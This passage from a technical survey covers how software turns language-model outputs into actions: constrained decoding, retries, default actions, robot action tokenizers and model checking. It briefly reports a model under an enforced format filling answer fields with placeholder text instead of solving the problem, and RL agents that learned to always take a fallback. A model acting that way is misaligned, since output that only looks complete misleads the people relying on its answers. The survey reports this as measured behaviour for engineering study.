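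A controller with a short list of actions can avoid nearly all this machinery by scoring complete outputs, as SayCan does, and dividing each score by the total. If the scores include the end-of-text token, the result is the model's distribution conditioned on the output being a listed action. Nie and colleagues likewise eliminated the error for JSON sets of up to 2,000 strings by computing c exactly.

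Exact conditioning can still be the wrong goal. A model that favours RIGHT may usually write "RIGHT, because the station is there". If only the bare word is permitted, conditioning discards these longer answers and lowers the share of RIGHT, even though the model chose RIGHT in all of them.

### Does a required format harm reasoning?

The distortion above arises while the model writes its answer. The required format may also interfere with the reasoning that comes before the answer.

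Tam and colleagues tested five models on mathematics and symbolic puzzles under increasingly strict conditions: free text, free text converted to a format in a second step, a format requested in the prompt, and an enforced JSON mode. The models generally reasoned worse under stricter formats. On classification tasks, however, they did about as well in JSON mode as in free text, and sometimes better.

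The order of the JSON fields explains one of their results. In a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every response, so it had to answer before it had reasoned. GPT-4o mini did much better with an enforced schema, scoring 91.7 per cent on school mathematics, against 94.6 for free text, and 86.1 per cent on the letter puzzle, against 83.1 for free text.

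According to Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) in *Constrained Decoding*, the company dottxt replied in 2024 that the comparison between constrained and unconstrained settings was unfair. A fair test has to change the mask but not the prompt.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models on three reasoning tests with four formats. Average accuracy was 61.5 per cent for free text, 57.3 per cent when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7 per cent when a mask also enforced it. Effects were statistically significant in 39 of the 72 combinations, and 36 of these were already present with the prompt alone. Most of the loss therefore came from the request. Letting the model answer freely and reformatting the answer in a second call recovered most of it.

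Three newer closed models lost almost nothing when the prompt merely asked for a format, but one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59 percentage points on mathematics when a mask enforced XML. Its output was valid XML, but it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model for enforced JSON only. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) predicts the worst trade-offs in models with fewer than three billion parameters, because handling the schema is a larger part of their task.

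The newest evidence supports masking. Nguyen and colleagues tested open models on matched prompts with and without masks, and accuracy was consistently equal or higher with them. On the letter puzzle, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 60.7 to 66.1 per cent when the mask required an answer of exactly four letters. Masks that enforced rules about which answers were possible helped more consistently than masks that enforced only format.

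They also have a proof. Fix the prompt and the reasoning, and assume that the mask permits the correct answer. The probability of that answer under the mask is then

P(correct) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ),

with one Z for each of its n tokens. No Z exceeds 1, so masking never makes the correct answer less likely.

This is compatible with Park and colleagues' findings. If "take milk" is the right command, the mask raises its probability from 0.36 to 0.40, as the proof requires, whereas conditioning would have raised it to 0.98.

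The proof also ignores the increased probability of a wrong action, which matters more to a controller than to a maths test. Suppose LEFT is correct for the model that couldn't tell left from right. The mask raises the probability of LEFT from 0.04 to 0.4, which the proof counts as an improvement, but it also raises RIGHT from 0.06 to 0.6. A maths test gives no marks for either a wrong answer or "I cannot tell", so only the gain affects the score. For a taxi, the two can have very different costs. If C_w is the cost of a wrong action and C_r the cost of a rejection, as before, the expected cost is 0.06 C_w + 0.90 C_r without the mask and 0.6 C_w with it. Masking is better only if a wrong turn costs less than 1.67 times as much as a rejection.

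On this evidence, a designer should let the model reason freely and mask only the action. Nguyen and colleagues tested a way to do this within one response, which added fewer than 15 tokens. But these experiments used maths problems and puzzles, not control tasks, and Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to function calling, where a constraint can encode which outputs are correct as well as their format. A list of available actions is a constraint of this kind, so the warning may apply to controllers too.

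### What the mask guarantees

If generation finishes, the output is one of the permitted strings. This prevents malformed outputs, and it also prevents out-of-vocabulary actions if the designer's list of actions matches the environment's. The parser can then use exact matching.

A fixed schema doesn't rule out actions that are unavailable in the current state, such as LEFT with an empty tank. To exclude them, the software has to rebuild the list of allowed actions for every state, so that an empty tank leaves only STAY. This is easy in chess, where a program can list the legal moves. It is harder on a website or in a real kitchen, where it may be impossible to tell whether an action is available without trying it, and where the situation can change while the model is generating an action.

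When STAY is the only action on the list, the taxi stays put whatever the model computes. The programmer's list determines the action, just as a default action would, even though the output looks like the model's choice. The mask is therefore part of the executed policy, and an analysis of the unmasked model describes a different controller.

A mask also lets through valid but unwise actions, such as RIGHT at position 2. (Judging safety is the job of a shield.)

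Some requests still produce no action because masking doesn't remove the limit on response length. Parys and colleagues note that a masked model may keep opening brackets without closing them, since the grammar permits each new one. Short action names avoid this, but responses can still reach the limit if the schema includes a free-text field for reasoning. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 per cent. They capped responses at 8,192 tokens, which may explain some of the remaining invalid outputs.

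The mask also needs at least one permitted token with a probability above zero. Otherwise Z is 0 and the software has no token to pick. A mask can only filter tokens that the model generates, but the taxi still needs a command when a provider's refusal replaces the action, or when a timeout or server error leaves no tokens to filter.

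## Retries and default actions

After an invalid output, the software can query the model again. If the retry also fails, or there is no time for one, the software must execute an action the model didn't choose.

### What a retry leaves over

Suppose 1 per cent of a controller's first outputs are invalid and the software retries each of them once. The failure rate after the retry is

0.01 × q,

where q is the probability that the retry fails, given that the first attempt failed. If the two attempts are independent, q is also 0.01 and the rate drops to 0.01 per cent. If half of the retries fail, it drops to 0.5 per cent. If the model is deterministic and receives the same prompt again, q is 1 and the rate stays at 1 per cent. Over 10,000 decisions, that means 1, 50 or 100 remaining failures.

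Full independence is unlikely, because both attempts respond to the same prompt and some prompts are harder than others. Suppose the model fails half the time in 2 per cent of the situations it meets, and never in the rest. Its average failure rate is 1 per cent, but every failure happens in a hard situation, where half the retries fail as well. More generally, let f(s) be the failure rate in state s. If attempts within a state are independent, then

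rate after one retry = average of f(s)² = (average of f)² + variance of f.

Squaring the average failure rate is correct only if the model fails equally often in every state, so a designer has to measure q. In the example, five retries would reduce the rate to 0.02 × 0.5⁶, or 0.03 per cent, but retries don't help in a state where the model always fails.

### Changing something between attempts

The simplest retry is to resample, which means sending the same prompt again and drawing new tokens. This works when an improbable token spoiled the first output, as with the stray markers in Gupta and colleagues' tool calls. Resampling doesn't help if the controller reuses the same random seed.

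Adding an error message changes the prompt, so even a deterministic model may produce a different output. LangChain's *Handle parsing errors*, a documentation page for an older release of the agent-building library, describes an early version of this kind of retry. By default, a badly formatted output stopped the agent, but an option made the library add the error message to the next prompt instead. In the page's example, the model responded to a trick question about Leonardo DiCaprio's middle name with a search term but didn't name the search tool. The library returned an error message that "Action:" was missing, and the next output had the right format.

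On a retry, the model may choose a different action from the one in the rejected output, which was clearly a search for "Leo DiCaprio". In another run, with the error message cut to 50 characters, the model next looked up "Personal life" and received Wikipedia's general article on that subject. These single demonstrations are weak evidence about which message works best, but they do show that the model makes a new decision on a retry and may not repair its earlier action.

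Neither kind of retry catches an unavailable action if only the parser can trigger a retry. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem et al., 2025) describes a web agent that checks every proposed action against the current page before executing it. The software inspects the page's accessibility tree, a structured list of its elements and their properties, and rejects clicks on disabled buttons and attempts to type in read-only fields. If the action is to open a web address, the software first tries it in a separate tab, which leaves the agent's own page unchanged. The model receives feedback on a rejected action and can retry up to five times.

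On 155 web tasks with GPT-4o, adding this check raised the success rate from 49.03 to 53.55 per cent. The gain is only seven tasks, so chance may account for part of it. The agent also generated slightly fewer actions per task, 8.67 instead of 9.17. WebOperator leaves rejected attempts out of the recorded history so that they don't appear in later prompts, but anyone who wants the failure rate before retries has to log them separately.

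### The world during a retry

Every retry requires another model call. In Chattopadhayay and Halder's experiments, the main agent averaged about four seconds per call (time per episode divided by number of calls). That delay is acceptable in a chess game, but a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 55 metres in that time.

While the software retries, a moving system keeps doing whatever it does without a new command, and this is its default action during that time. The situation may also change during a retry. If a pedestrian steps onto the road after the software has written the prompt, the output "drive on" parses correctly but is based on an empty road. The software should read the state again before each retry, and it needs a deadline after which it stops retrying and executes the default action.

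### When the action has already happened

All the retries described so far happen before an action reaches the environment. An error can also occur after the software sends the action. Suppose it sends LEFT to a taxi at position 2 and the connection times out. Either the command never arrived, or the taxi moved to position 1 and only the confirmation was lost. The software receives the same error in both cases. If the taxi has already moved and the software sends LEFT again, the taxi ends up one position too far left.

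Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, add three other ways in which a response can mislead. A change may have happened but not yet be visible, an action may have had only part of its effect, or another program may have changed the state since the agent last read it. Their remedy, verify-before-retry, checks the world before repeating anything:

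1. The software sends the action with an idempotency key, an identifier by which a server that supports such keys can recognise a repeated request and apply it only once.
2. If the response clearly reports success or failure, the software accepts it.
3. If the response is ambiguous, the software waits, reads the state and tests a postcondition, which is a condition that holds only if the action has had its full effect. For LEFT from position 2, the postcondition is that the taxi is at position 1.
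4. If the postcondition holds, the software records a success. If it doesn't hold, the software sends the action again with the same key. If the reading is inconclusive, it waits and checks again.

This was tested in a simulated office system with a Gemini Flash-Lite agent. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The simulator injected faults at three levels. At the highest, a call had a 35 per cent chance of timing out after the agent sent it.

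| Task, highest fault level | Measure | Blind retry | Verify-before-retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Success | 64% | 100% |
| Activate customer | Runs with duplicate actions | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Success | 96% | 100% |
| Record invoice | Runs with duplicate actions | 76% | 20% |

Each percentage comes from 25 runs. The blind agent's prompt also included an instruction to omit idempotency keys, so the comparison measures their combined effect with the check. The task allows only one message, yet the paper reports full success alongside 20 per cent duplicates, probably because its formal success condition for this task covers the customer's status but not the number of messages.

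In a separate test at the medium fault level, blind retrying succeeded in about 58 per cent of runs and verify-before-retry in about 72 per cent. An agent that checked and never retried succeeded in about 80 per cent and produced the fewest duplicates. These results raise doubts about retrying, since most of the benefit seems to come from checking and each retry creates another chance for a fault. The test used a simulator with hand-written postconditions. A check that reads outdated information can still lead to a duplicate.

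Actions that only read information don't need this protection. Dihan and colleagues identify them from the browser's network traffic, since requests that fetch data rarely change anything on the server, unlike requests that submit or delete it. Predicting whether an action will be destructive is harder, and only about 37 per cent of the actions their software flagged in advance as potentially destructive turned out to be so.

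### Choosing a default

When the retries run out, the software executes the default action. That action alone determines what happens next to the taxi waiting at position 1 with two units of fuel.

| Default | The taxi at (1, 2) | Harmless when | Damaging when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Stays at (1, 2) | The system is at rest and can wait | Standing still is dangerous, or failures recur and the task never ends |
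| Repeat the last action | LEFT, reaches the station | The right command changes slowly, as in steering along a straight road | The action should happen once, like a payment, or the situation has changed |
| Random action | Reaches the station, stays, or drives away, with equal probability | Every available action is easy to undo | Any available action is dangerous |
| First available action | LEFT, if the list begins with LEFT | Somebody has ordered the list by safety in each state | The order is arbitrary |
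| Fixed cautious action | LEFT, if the designer chose "towards the fuel" | The action is available and safe wherever outputs fail | A state occurs that the designer didn't consider |
| End the episode | Stops short of the station | Stopping leaves everything in a safe condition | The system stops halfway through a task, or a machine loses control while moving |
| Hand over to a person | Waits for instructions | A person is present and has time to understand the situation | The danger develops faster than a person can respond |

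Repeating the last action gets the taxi to the station, but only by luck. If the previous command had been RIGHT, it would have sent the taxi away from the fuel. The random default sends the taxi to (2, 1) one time in three, where it has too little fuel left to reach the station.

A default action of doing nothing can trap a deterministic controller in a loop. If the taxi stays at (1, 2), the encoder writes the same prompt, the model produces the same invalid sentence and the software executes STAY again, indefinitely. A default that leaves the state unchanged is therefore equivalent to an identical retry with q equal to 1.

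When a website shows a captcha, a test meant to tell people from programs, WebOperator hands control to a person. This works because the task can wait a minute for the person to respond. Someone who suddenly receives control of a moving car has less time than that to react.

A fixed default action is safe only if it belongs to Safe(s), the set of safe actions in state s, for every state s in which an invalid output can occur. If the taxi's only danger is an empty tank and standing still uses no fuel, STAY meets this condition, although a taxi that always stays never reaches its destination. Now suppose a railway line crosses the road at position 2, a train is coming, and an invalid output can occur at position 1, 2 or 3. LEFT from position 3 and RIGHT from position 1 both take the taxi onto the track, and STAY at position 2 leaves it there. Each position has two safe actions, but every action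 is fatal at one of the positions, so no fixed default is safe.

The default then has to depend on the state. For example, when WebOperator lands on a page that doesn't exist, it goes back or closes the tab, depending on the context. Such a rule is a second controller and needs its own safety argument, which backup controllers are meant to come with. The default also changes any probability verified for the executed policy, and slight harm from each use of the default can add up to serious harm over thousands of steps.

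### A complete protocol

Chattopadhayay and Halder specify every step from the model's output to the default action for their Belief-State Engine, software that calculates the probability of each hidden state of the environment and gives the model those probabilities instead of the history. One of their two test problems is Tiger, in which an agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. The agent loses 1 point each time it listens, and listening correctly indicates where the tiger is 85 per cent of the time. It gains 10 points for opening the treasure door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door.

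The model is prompted to end its output with a line consisting of "ACTION:" and the name of an action. The parser accepts only an exact match and otherwise returns ⊥. The first call uses a temperature of 0.3, which allows some randomness. If the parser returns ⊥, the software calls the model once more at temperature zero, where the model almost always produces its most probable tokens. The retry can correct an error caused by an unlikely token, but it does not help if the most probable output is malformed.

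If the retry also fails, the software executes a default action for that domain. In Tiger the default is "listen", which leaves the tiger where it is and provides more information. In the other test problem, a simulated attack on a computer network, the specification names "no-op-scan" as the default, but the code that produced the results used "wait". The environment's action list contains "wait" and scans of particular machines, but no "no-op-scan", so the specified default would itself have been an out-of-vocabulary action.

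The software logs every invalid output (⊥) and how it handled each one, and episodes with default actions stay in the results, so the scores describe the executed policy. Chattopadhayay and Halder call the fallback rate a first-class metric, but their paper doesn't report it. The average number of model calls per episode gives a rough idea. In Tiger, their agent averaged 2.45 calls per episode for 1.45 listens and one door opening, which leaves no room for retries.

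In the network problem, each episode has 30 steps. The agent with the Belief-State Engine made 32.7 calls per episode, an agent that received only the latest observation made 30.8, and one that kept its own written summary made 30.0. If all the extra calls were retries, the first attempt failed in about 9, 2.7 and 0 per cent of decisions respectively. The rate of default actions could be anywhere from zero to those figures, since a successful retry needs no default. A limit of 256 tokens per response may have contributed to the failures, because the model writes its reasoning before the action line and could be cut off before reaching it. A retry under the same limit could easily fail in the same way.

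One of their ablations shows that a harmless action can use up an entire episode if nothing interrupts it. They disabled the step that updates the probabilities after each observation, so the prompt for Tiger never changed. In 23 of 25 episodes, the agent listened until time ran out. The model chose "listen" here, but the default action would produce the same result if the model kept giving invalid outputs to an unchanging prompt.

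### Training a model to fall back

The defaults so far are a programmer's choice. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, instead make the fallback one of the model's own options and train the model to take it when success is unlikely. Their reward has three values:

- 1 for success,
- c for falling back, where c lies between 0 and 1,
- 0 for an error.

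An attempt that succeeds with probability p has an expected reward of p, so attempting is worthwhile only if p is greater than c. If a designer sets c to 0.8, the model should attempt only tasks on which it has more than an 80% chance of success.

Standard reinforcement learning handled this reward badly. In one maze, the agent could head for the goal or for a safe square that was much easier to reach. With c at 0.4, two common algorithms ended up always going to the safe square. With c at 0.1, one of them stopped using it altogether. This happens because the training signal shrinks as one outcome comes to dominate, so a model that falls back in 99.9 per cent of attempts gets almost no signal to try for success again.

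Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error)).

A logarithm gets steeper as its argument approaches zero, so rare successes still strongly influence training. When c is 0, only success counts, and avoiding errors comes to dominate as c approaches 1.

They applied this to a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters, with "I don't know" as the fallback. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the error rate fell from 79.1 per cent at the boldest setting to 8.9 per cent at the most cautious, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Most of the answers that the fallback replaced would therefore have been wrong.

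Minesweeper is closer to a control task, because the model reveals one cell at a time and a single mine ends the game. Falling back means avoiding mines without finishing the board. Training without a reward for falling back produced 67.4 per cent success and 17.0 per cent errors on 500 new puzzles. With the fallback reward c set to 0.5, success rose to 77.4 per cent and errors fell to 6.0 per cent. Arora and colleagues suggest that safer play also leads to positions that are easier to finish. Without the fallback reward, errors became more frequent late in the game, when gambling on a cell was often the only way left to earn any reward.

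Arora and colleagues tested small models on short tasks, not coding agents or long assignments. The maze also had a square that was safe by construction, with a clear path to it. They acknowledge that a suitable fallback can be hard to specify and may differ greatly between domains, so training doesn't remove the problem of the railway crossing.

A trained fallback has an advantage over a programmer's default because the model chooses it, so an analysis of the model's choices will include it. But the model still has to output the fallback as text, which can fail like any other output, so the software also needs its own default.

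## Robot policies that emit action tokens

A vision-language-action model is a language model adapted to control a robot. It takes camera images and an instruction, such as "stack the buckets", and outputs tokens that stand for movement. A robot arm typically needs seven numbers at every time step: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for opening or closing it. The parser that turns tokens into these numbers is usually called a decoder.

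Most of these models output a chunk, a block of movements for many time steps. A policy might predict 32 steps, execute the first 16 and then process new images. A single malformed output can therefore leave the robot without valid movements for 16 steps.

### Total and partial decoders

*OAT* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that a decoder should be a total function, returning a valid chunk for every possible token sequence. A partial decoder returns a chunk for only some sequences and gives no result (⊥ in the earlier sections) for the others.

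Binning gives a total decoder. It divides each number's range into equal intervals, usually 256, and uses one token per interval. If the gripper can move sideways by −10 to 10 millimetres per step, token 192 (counting from 0) means 5.04 millimetres, the middle of its interval. With seven numbers per step, the tenth token is always the third number of the second step, so a wrong token corrupts only one number. For 32 steps, the software can stop the model after 32 × 7 = 224 tokens, and the result always decodes.

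Binning is slow. In Liu and colleagues' tests on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, a policy that used binning took 517 milliseconds to produce a chunk of actions. With FAST, a tokenizer from the company Physical Intelligence, the average chunk used 44 tokens and took 114 milliseconds. But FAST's decoder is partial, meaning that some token sequences can't be decoded into actions.

### How FAST compresses a movement

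FAST starts with a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a series of numbers as a sum of waves. For N values x₀ to x_(N−1), the coefficient of wave k is

X_k = a_k × the sum over n of xₙ cos(πk(2n + 1) / 2N),

where a₀ is √(1/N) and every other a_k is √(2/N). The first coefficient captures the average, the second a slow drift from one end of the chunk to the other, and later ones capture finer and finer detail.

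Take an arm with two joints and a chunk of four steps. Joint A turns by 1, 2, 3 and 4 degrees, and joint B stays still. Joint A's coefficients are 5, −2.23, 0 and −0.16, which round to 5, −2, 0 and 0. Reversing the transform gives 1.19, 1.96, 3.04 and 3.81 degrees, which is close to the original even though half of the coefficients are now zero. (FAST multiplies the coefficients by a scale factor before rounding, so its real error is smaller.)

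FAST then writes the coefficients of all joints in one row, with the slowest waves first:

5, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

The row alternates between values for joint A and joint B, starting with A. Finally, byte-pair encoding, a compression method that language models also use for text, replaces each common run of numbers with a single token. The three tokens (5, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0) might cover this row.

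To decode, the software expands the tokens, arranges the coefficients in a grid of time steps by joints, and reverses the transform. The grid here is four by two, so it needs exactly eight coefficients. If the model outputs a token for (0, 0, 0) instead of (0, 0, 0, 0), there are only seven. A real chunk of 16 steps and seven dimensions needs exactly 112. The software can't enforce this by counting tokens, as it can with binning, because tokens expand to different numbers of coefficients. The model was trained only on sequences with the right total, but ordinary generation doesn't enforce it.

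### A check on 300 windows

In *ReAT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) checked how often this happens with one policy that used FAST, which they had trained to stack buckets with a real robot arm. They took 300 windows from nine demonstrations held out of training and decoded two token sequences for each window, one that FAST had encoded from the human expert's movement and one that the policy generated from the same observations.

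| Source of the tokens | Failed to decode |
|---|---|
| Expert's movement | 0 of 300 |
| Policy, sampling at random among the ten likeliest tokens | 263 of 300 (87.7%) |
| Policy, always taking the likeliest token | 251 of 300 (83.7%) |

Every failure was an output with the wrong number of coefficients. The first row rules out a broken tokenizer, and the last two rows rule out random sampling as the main cause, since the policy failed almost as often without it. Retrying wouldn't have made this controller reliable, because five sampled attempts in a row would all fail about half the time, even if they were independent.

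These rates come from only one task and one exported policy. Zhan and colleagues trained the policy on 90 demonstrations, far fewer than large vision-language-action models learn from. Windows from the same demonstration also resemble one another, so 300 of them carry less information than 300 separate situations would. The check was also done offline on states that the expert had reached, and a policy acting on its own will reach other states.

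On the physical robot, the policy with FAST, the policy with binning and a diffusion policy each failed all 20 of their trials. The task was evidently hard for all three. The FAST policy's failures are weak evidence of a decoder problem, because the diffusion policy also failed and it produces continuous movements, with no tokens to decode.

### What the robot does after a failed decode

Published accounts of FAST's default action conflict. *ActionCodec2* (Dong, Liu et al., 2026) states that decoding aborts and the policy emits a stationary rest action for the whole chunk. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (Lee, Park et al., 2026) states that π0-FAST, a vision-language-action model built on FAST, outputs actions computed from dataset statistics.

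Both could be describing the same behaviour. Dong and colleagues scale every dimension so that −1 and 1 correspond to the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data. If the decoder returns zeros when it fails, the software converts each zero back to the midpoint between those percentiles in physical units. That means "stand still" only if the midpoint is zero. If the percentiles for sideways movement were −2 and 6 millimetres per step, the supposed rest action would move the robot 2 millimetres per step, or 32 millimetres over 16 steps.

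This is a guess at how the accounts fit together, and versions of the software may differ. Anyone who deploys such a robot can test their own version by giving the decoder a sequence with 111 coefficients and recording the commands it outputs. The test is worth doing because a safety argument that assumes the robot stops would be wrong if it drifts.

### Pad or stop?

The software can repair a sequence of the wrong length by adding zeros to the end if it is too short or cutting off the end if it is too long. Dong and colleagues do this and report that it improved FAST's performance. Liu and colleagues call the same repair catastrophic and would rather have the robot do nothing.

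The two-joint arm shows how both can be partly right. In each row below, one wrong token leaves the sequence one coefficient short, and the software appends a zero.

| Wrong token | Coefficients after padding | Joint A, degrees per step | Joint B, degrees per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.19, 1.96, 3.04, 3.81 | 0 throughout |
| (0, 0, 0) for (0, 0, 0, 0) | 5, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.19, 1.96, 3.04, 3.81 | 0 throughout |
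| (5) for (5, 0) | 5, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5 throughout | −1 throughout |
| (0) for (5, 0) | 0, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 throughout | −1 throughout |

Padding restores the movement perfectly when the gap is at the end, but a gap near the beginning shifts joint A's −2 into joint B's position. In the last row, the wrong joint moves in the wrong direction.

Liu and colleagues argue from cases like the lower rows, where a coefficient is missing from the middle and everything after it shifts. Dong and colleagues argue from errors in the tail, where the coefficients are mostly near zero and adding or removing a few changes little. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from how many non-zero coefficients follow the error. Neither group bases its argument on a count of where real policies go wrong, and the software can't locate the gap from the total number of coefficients. A researcher could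 get part of the answer with little effort by swapping tokens at known places in expert sequences and comparing the repaired movements with the originals.

The two sides also offer different kinds of evidence. Liu and colleagues reason from the structure of the transform and don't test padding against stopping. Dong and colleagues cite experiments but don't give a number where they state the improvement. Their FAST policy succeeded in 92.8 per cent of LIBERO episodes, against 23.0 per cent for Liu and colleagues' FAST policy. This gap is almost no evidence about padding, because Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained model, whereas Liu and colleagues used a small four-layer network.

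Even a well-measured gain in task success would be weak evidence of safety. LIBERO scores an episode on whether the robot completes the task, so an arm that lurches sideways, recovers and finishes gets the same score as one that moves smoothly. An arm that stands still for too long fails. Another experiment by Dong and colleagues suggests how much standing still can reduce success. FAST's 92.8 per cent came from a simulator that paused while the model computed. When the simulator kept running and they sent zero motion whenever no action was ready, its success rate fell to 35.9 per cent. Padding would therefore probably beat stopping on task success even if Liu and colleagues are entirely right about the danger.

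As with any lenient parser, whether padding is the better choice depends on how much harm its wrong movements do, and a success rate doesn't record that. A safety comparison would have to measure collisions, contact forces and joint speeds after each kind of response. (If the robot stopped after every failed decode, a policy that fails as often as the one in Zhan and colleagues' check would stand still for about five chunks out of six.)

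### Counting coefficients during generation

Constrained decoding can prevent the wrong total. Lee and colleagues apply it to FAST with a mask that tracks how many coefficients are still missing and how many tokens are left in a fixed budget. The budget is needed because the robot executes one 400-millisecond chunk while the model computes the next, which has to be ready before the current one runs out.

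The mask allows a token only if the missing coefficients can still be supplied exactly within the token limit. Suppose eight coefficients are missing, two tokens are left, and every token expands to 1, 3 or 5 coefficients. The next token may expand to 3 or 5, because 3 + 5 = 8. The mask blocks tokens that expand to 1, because no single token could supply the remaining seven.

Before deployment, the software works out every such case in a table. Let T(i, c) be true if at most i tokens can supply exactly c coefficients. T(0, 0) is true, T(0, c) is false for every other c, and

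T(i, c) is true if T(i − 1, c) is true, or if T(i − 1, c − C_v) is true for some token v,

where C_v is the number of coefficients in token v. During generation, the mask needs only one lookup per candidate token. Every sequence then decodes, and it does so within the budget, which gives a limit on the delay as well, provided that outside delays such as the network's stay within their assumed bounds.

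But the mask checks only the total. Suppose the policy outputs (5) instead of (5, 0) and the mask later steers it to a run of five zeros instead of four. The row has eight coefficients and decodes without an error, but joint B turns backwards, as it did after padding. The model might adjust its later tokens to the earlier mistake, since it generates each token based on the previous ones, but the mask doesn't force it to. Two such errors can also cancel out by chance in unconstrained generation, so even there a correct total doesn't prove that every coefficient is in its place. With this mask, all 300 of the policy's sequences in Zhan and colleagues' check would have decoded, but decoding alone wouldn't have made any of the movements correct.

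Dong and colleagues' own tokenizer avoids the shifting by having each token fill particular slots, such as "vertical movement at step 3". A mask allows only tokens that fill the next empty slot without overlapping a full one. A token for a single slot is always available, so generation can always continue. They observed no malformed output in 12,510 evaluation episodes.

### Making every sequence decodable

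The other remedy is a tokenizer that can decode any sequence of tokens and keeps the sequences short enough to generate quickly. Liu and colleagues built OAT (Ordered Action Tokenization) to do both. One neural network compresses a chunk of 32 steps into eight tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, and a second network turns those tokens back into a chunk, which always has the right shape whatever the tokens are.

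During training, Liu and colleagues hide a random number of tokens at the end of the sequence, and the decoder has to reconstruct the movement from the rest. The first tokens therefore come to encode the rough shape of the movement, and the later ones its details. A policy that runs out of time after four tokens still has a complete but coarser chunk. Zhan and colleagues' ReAT has the same property, but each of its tokens encodes the error left by the previous ones.

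These decoders can decode every action token, but they are not guaranteed to decode the words and markers that a model's vocabulary may also contain, so a small mask is still necessary. Zhan and colleagues' software, for example, blocks the beginning- and end-of-sequence markers while the policy generates a movement.

On LIBERO, Liu and colleagues' policy succeeded in 56.3 per cent of episodes with OAT and 23.0 per cent with FAST. OAT can decode every token sequence, but that can't fully explain its advantage, because binning can too and succeeded in only 14.4 per cent. The order of the tokens evidently matters a good deal, because success fell to 35.2 per cent when Liu and colleagues trained OAT without hiding tokens, although every sequence still decoded.

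A total decoder also removes a warning that the policy may be failing. Liu and colleagues describe FAST's undecodable state as a "necessary safety assertion", since it stops a corrupted sequence from becoming a movement. Their own tokenizer, OAT, has no such state. Eight tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000 allow 10²⁴ sequences, almost all of them unlike anything in the training data, and OAT's decoder turns each one into a movement. If a camera fails and the policy outputs nonsense, FAST may well reject it, though it wasn't designed to, while OAT will move the arm. A designer who switches to a total decoder needs another way to detect a failing policy.

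Limits on the output help only a little. Zhan and colleagues' software restricts every decoded number to the range in the training data and to what the robot's controller accepts, but they note that these limits "do not guarantee safe motion". If the arm may descend 10 millimetres per step, 16 permitted steps can lower it 160 millimetres. That could bring the gripper to the rim of a bucket or press it into somebody's hand, and the tokens would decode equally well either way.

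## Verifying the model together with its parser and default action

Parsers, masks and default actions deal with one decision at a time, but whether the taxi ever runs out of fuel depends on a sequence of decisions, some made by the model and some by a programmer in advance. Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a controller is to reach a bad state at any point in a run. Gross and colleagues applied it to language models in 2025 and say they were the first to do so. Their tool extends COOL-MC, which Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) built for neural networks trained by reinforcement learning.

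### From a controller to a probability

The user supplies an MDP, a language model, a state encoder, a parser with its default action, and a safety requirement.

The user writes the MDP in PRISM, a modelling language made up of short commands. In the running example, the command for LEFT would be

`[LEFT] pos>0 & fuel>0 -> 1 : (pos'=pos-1) & (fuel'=fuel-1);`

The guard, the condition before the arrow, makes LEFT available only when the taxi is away from the station and has fuel. The update after the arrow gives a probability and the new values of the variables. On ice, a command would have several updates, each with its own probability.

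The requirement is a formula in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). P(F empty) is the probability of eventually reaching a state labelled "empty", where F means "finally". Adding a limit turns it into a yes-or-no question, such as whether P(F empty) is at most 0.01.

The tool then builds the induced Markov chain state by state:

1. It takes a state that has no action yet, beginning with the initial state.
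2. It encodes the state as a prompt, runs the model and parses the output. If the parser finds no valid action, it returns its default.
3. It looks up the transition function Tr for this state and action, and adds every next state with a probability above zero.
4. It repeats this until every state in the chain has an action.

The tool runs the language model only on the reachable states and records what the parser returns. It doesn't analyse the model's internals, so the model's size and design don't matter. Skipping unreachable states also saves a lot of work. In a collision-avoidance problem that Gross, Jansen and colleagues tested, the full MDP had about 1.1 million states and 119 million transitions, and the checker ran out of memory. The chain for one trained policy had 29 million transitions, which the checker could handle.

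The checker is Storm, an open-source program that Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, describe in a tutorial. Let x(s) be the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state from s. Then

- x(s) = 1 if s is unsafe,
- x(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to an unsafe state,
- x(s) = the sum over all next states s′ of Tr(s, π(s))(s′) × x(s′) otherwise.

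This gives one linear equation per state, and the answer is x(s₀). Storm calculates it from the whole chain, whereas a simulation would estimate it from a sample of runs. Gross and colleagues call the results exact, while Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, more carefully says "up to a small numerical error".

### The taxi at position 1, solved

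Suppose the model outputs LEFT in every state with fuel except (1, 2), where it writes a sentence about heading for the station and the parser extracts no action from it.

With LEFT as the default, the chain runs from (2, 3) to (1, 2) to (0, 1), where the episode ends. No state in it has an empty tank, so P(F empty) = 0.

With RIGHT as the default, the taxi drives from (1, 2) back to (2, 1). The model outputs LEFT there, and the taxi reaches (1, 0), one position short of the station with an empty tank. Every transition has probability 1, so P(F empty) = 1.

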